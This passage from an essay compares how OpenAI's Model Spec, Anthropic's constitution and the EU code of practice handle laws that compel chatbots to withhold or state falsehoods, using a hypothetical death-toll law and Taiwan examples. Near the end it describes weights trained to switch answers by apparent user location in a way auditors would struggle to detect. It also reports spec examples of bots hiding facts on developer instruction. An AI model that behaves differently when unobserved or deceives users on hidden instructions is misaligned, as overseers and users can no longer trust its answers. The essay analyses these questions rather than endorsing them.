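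The Spec allows more falsehood in products built by other companies. Explicit instructions, including those from a developer that uses OpenAI's API, can override "Do not lie". In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells its bot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure". In another, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action without telling users about the instruction. A ministry that built its own chatbot could try to instruct it in the same way to give the official death toll, even if no law required it. The ban on manipulation applies to every product, but a ministry would be unlikely to describe its instructions as manipulation.

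OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends letting explicit instructions change truthfulness and objectivity because this keeps the change transparent. The change is transparent to users who give the instruction themselves, but not when a company or government puts it in a prompt they can't see. In the same post, OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. As worded, the pledge has no legal exception and does not mention filters or post-training.

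The Spec's Tiananmen Square example shows that a rule's protection from localization depends on its level. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", the approved answer describes the 1989 massacre and adds that China censors discussion of it. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and a pleasant paragraph about the square's monuments. But this rule is only a guideline, and the limit on localization protects only rules above that level. Other parts of the Spec protect the answer more strongly, because they classify refusing controversial subjects as a form of steering and deliberately withholding an important fact as a lie.

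OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and reports that the red-line principles are unchanged and the ranking of instructions is fundamentally the same. The exception for legal compliance is one of those principles, so it should still apply. The Spec's explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", which Mowshowitz dislikes. If OpenAI treated a state's required account of history as such a law, obeying it would outrank honesty, which is still only a default. However, the older wording already mentioned breaking laws, so the change may make little difference.

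One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that represents the higher estimates as true fails that standard if it gives 12 as the established toll, whatever the law says, but meets it if it attributes the figure to the government. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also wants its models to use more judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model can judge whether section 14 covers a question about the number of wounded only if the developer has told it that section 14 is a law and what that law covers.

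### Anthropic's constitution and the European code

Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this document is a crucial part of training and that it gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A legal mandate is hard to fit into a description of character. "Be honest, except about Port Velis when in Estavia" could work as a rule, but it would be a strange character trait, and a developer would struggle to give the model a sincere reason for it other than that Estavia requires it.

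The constitution's January 2026 text is stricter about honesty than OpenAI's Spec. Claude should basically never lie or create a false impression through selective framing, although it may decline to share information. A business customer can restrict what Claude talks about but cannot direct it to deceive users against their interests. On politics, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, without pretending that clear facts are in doubt. The rule of law is one of many values Claude should weigh, and conscience is meant as a safeguard in case the law itself goes badly wrong.

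Under this approach, Claude could withhold the estimates of the Port Velis toll or attribute the government's figure to the government, but it should not state that figure as fact. OpenAI's Spec has a stronger notice requirement because ChatGPT must give a reason. Under the constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why.

European regulators may see more of these documents than the public does. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing a model's intended behaviour. The description must cover the model's principles, how it ranks instructions, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. A restriction that makes the model refuse a topic clearly belongs in the description, but one that makes it steer its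 answers is easier to leave out unless the developer lists it as a principle.

### Whose law, and whose values?

If a specification records laws as outside rules, its developer still has to decide which laws the model should obey. One answer is to defer to each country's own laws. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes the legal scholar John Nay's view that alignment should aim at "democratically endorsed law". On this view, the French parliament has a more legitimate claim than a company in San Francisco to decide how France treats Holocaust denial. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a related proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Human agents have the same duty, so an accountant may not commit fraud even if a client asks.

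But the accountant's duty concerns actions, and the law rarely requires accountants to profess a belief. Refusing to launder money is a different kind of compliance from reciting a death toll that the law prescribes. Under O'Keefe's earlier definition, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), an AI complies with "some defined set" of human-made rules, but somebody still has to define that set. The word "democratically" in Nay's formula also excludes many of the laws that cause the most difficulty.

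Citizens govern themselves only if they can find out what their government has done. This limits the argument for deferring to the law out of respect for self-government. A law that hides how many people soldiers shot weakens citizens' control over their government, which was the reason to defer. The argument gives much more support to France's ban on Holocaust denial, which does not stop French voters from judging their own government.

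Others would use universal human rights as a minimum standard. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and permits restrictions only if they are necessary for purposes such as national security or protecting other people's rights. In 2011 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with it. Section 14 would surely fail that test. France's law is harder to judge, because the same committee upheld a French conviction for Holocaust denial in 1996. A human rights standard would therefore rule out the worst mandates but leave others in dispute. China has signed but not ratified the treaty, and its government would object that a foreign company has no authority to enforce it. OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" in its Spec, but the red lines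 do not refer to a treaty or a court that could settle such disputes.

A third position leaves the choice to users. It draws on research into pluralistic alignment, the problem of making one model serve people with different values. In a 2024 paper, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three designs. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable model adopts a perspective on request, and a distributional model reproduces the mix of views in a population. Asked about Taiwan, the first would set out the main positions and the second would argue for whichever one the user chose. The third would give users in China the views common there, which state media and censorship have helped to form, so it could repeat the government's line even without a legal mandate. User choice suits opinions much better than facts such as a death toll, which don't depend on what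 the user prefers.

The last position is to obey laws that require silence but refuse to serve a country whose law requires falsehood. This gives a developer a clear point at which to stop. Leaving may push users towards chatbots that give more false answers, which is a serious harm if the withdrawn chatbot would have been wrong about one event but reliable about medicine. Still, if a model asserts even one required falsehood in its own voice, users have no way to know which of its other answers to trust. Only this position needs an exact line between withholding and asserting, which is harder to draw than it seems.

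### Four answers about Taiwan

Suppose someone in China asks a chatbot, "Is Taiwan part of China?" Without legal constraints, a good answer would explain that Taiwan has its own elected government, that the People's Republic, founded in 1949, claims the island but has never governed it, and that most countries have diplomatic relations with Beijing rather than Taipei. A developer whose chatbot cannot legally give this answer has four broad alternatives.

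| Form | Example | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Taiwan is an island with about 23 million people and a large semiconductor industry." | Nothing about the missing answer |
| Refusal with notice | "Chinese law prevents this service from answering questions about Taiwan's political status." | What is missing, and why |
| Attributed official position | "The Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China. Chinese law limits what else this service can tell you." | Whose position it is, and that the answer is incomplete |
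| False assertion | "Beijing governs Taiwan, and every country recognizes this." | Nothing, unless they already know better |

The silent answer contains no false statement, but it appears complete to a user who asked about Taiwan's status. OpenAI's Spec would treat this as lying by omission if the missing information would materially change the user's understanding. The refusal gives the user less information about Taiwan but is more honest, because withholding is acceptable rather than deceptive when the user can tell that something is missing.

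Attributing a position to Beijing is accurate wherever the user lives, because Beijing does hold it. But a chatbot that always reports Beijing's view and never Taipei's is misleading even if every sentence is true, so the second sentence in the example is essential. If the law forbids that sentence, refusing to answer is safer than giving the first sentence alone.

DeepSeek's stock paragraph, which calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China, falls between the last two rows. Who governs Taiwan is a matter of fact, but its legal status is disputed. The paragraph states Beijing's claim in the model's own voice as though it were undisputed, which is false even if one accepts Beijing's legal argument. Adding "The Chinese government's position is that" would fix the sentence, and a developer that refuses to assert falsehoods should insist on those words.

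Chinese assessors might accept the attributed answer, since it does not contradict the official position. The notice is riskier for the developer because it draws attention to censorship. A refusal may count towards the 5 percent limit.

### One model, two laws

The attributed answer also helps when two countries' laws conflict. Suppose Maravia, Estavia's neighbour, bans AI services from presenting 12 as the true Port Velis toll, because some of the dead were Maravian. A model that gives everyone the same answer must then choose one that both countries allow.

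| Answer | Legal in Estavia? | Legal in Maravia? |
|---|---|---|
| "Twelve people died." | Yes | No |
| "Historians estimate that 90 to 140 people died." | No | Yes |
| "The Estavian government puts the toll at 12." | Yes | Yes |
| An answer with no death toll | Yes | Yes |

When countries only ban certain answers, at least one answer, such as a refusal, is usually legal in all of them, but when they require certain answers, there may be none. If Estavia amended section 14 to require models to state the toll of 12 as established fact, no answer would satisfy both countries' laws, and *E* ∩ *M* would be empty. Adding another country's law can shrink the set of shared answers or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

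Even when a shared answer exists, a developer should hesitate to give it to everyone. A student in Peru would miss out on the historians' estimates because two distant governments disagree. With outside rules, the developer can give Estavians and Maravians the answers that their laws allow and give the student the full account. It needs the shared answer only when both laws cover the same conversation, as when someone in Maravia uses an Estavian company's app. If there is no shared answer, a rule in OpenAI's Spec is a useful analogy. Under that rule, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict, which for a chatbot means a refusal with a notice. If either law also punishes refusals, the company has to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets.

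A developer that sold the same model in China and to the US Energy Department would face this problem in practice. An answer that gave both Beijing's and Taipei's positions on Taiwan's status would satisfy the department's neutrality clause, but a Chinese assessor might treat Taipei's position as undermining national unity. An answer that gave only Beijing's position might satisfy the assessor but violate the neutrality clause.

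A filter that applies separate rules to Chinese users would not help the model reach the 90 percent pass mark in China's standard. A system prompt might help because it acts before the model answers, but the standard does not settle this. A cautious developer would therefore train the constraint into the weights, and would then need a second set of weights for the American contract.

It could instead train one set of weights to switch answers when the conversation appears to come from China. Users could get around the switch by claiming to be elsewhere, and the model might also apply it to a Chinese speaker in Toronto. Auditors would also have trouble detecting it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is much harder to catch than the general misalignment they measured.

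A developer that releases open weights does not know where people will run the model. It can leave the rules for Estavia and Maravia out of the weights and supply them as separate files. A company operating in either country then adds that country's file to its own system prompt and filters. That company is the one subject to the local law, and it can remove the file when the law changes.
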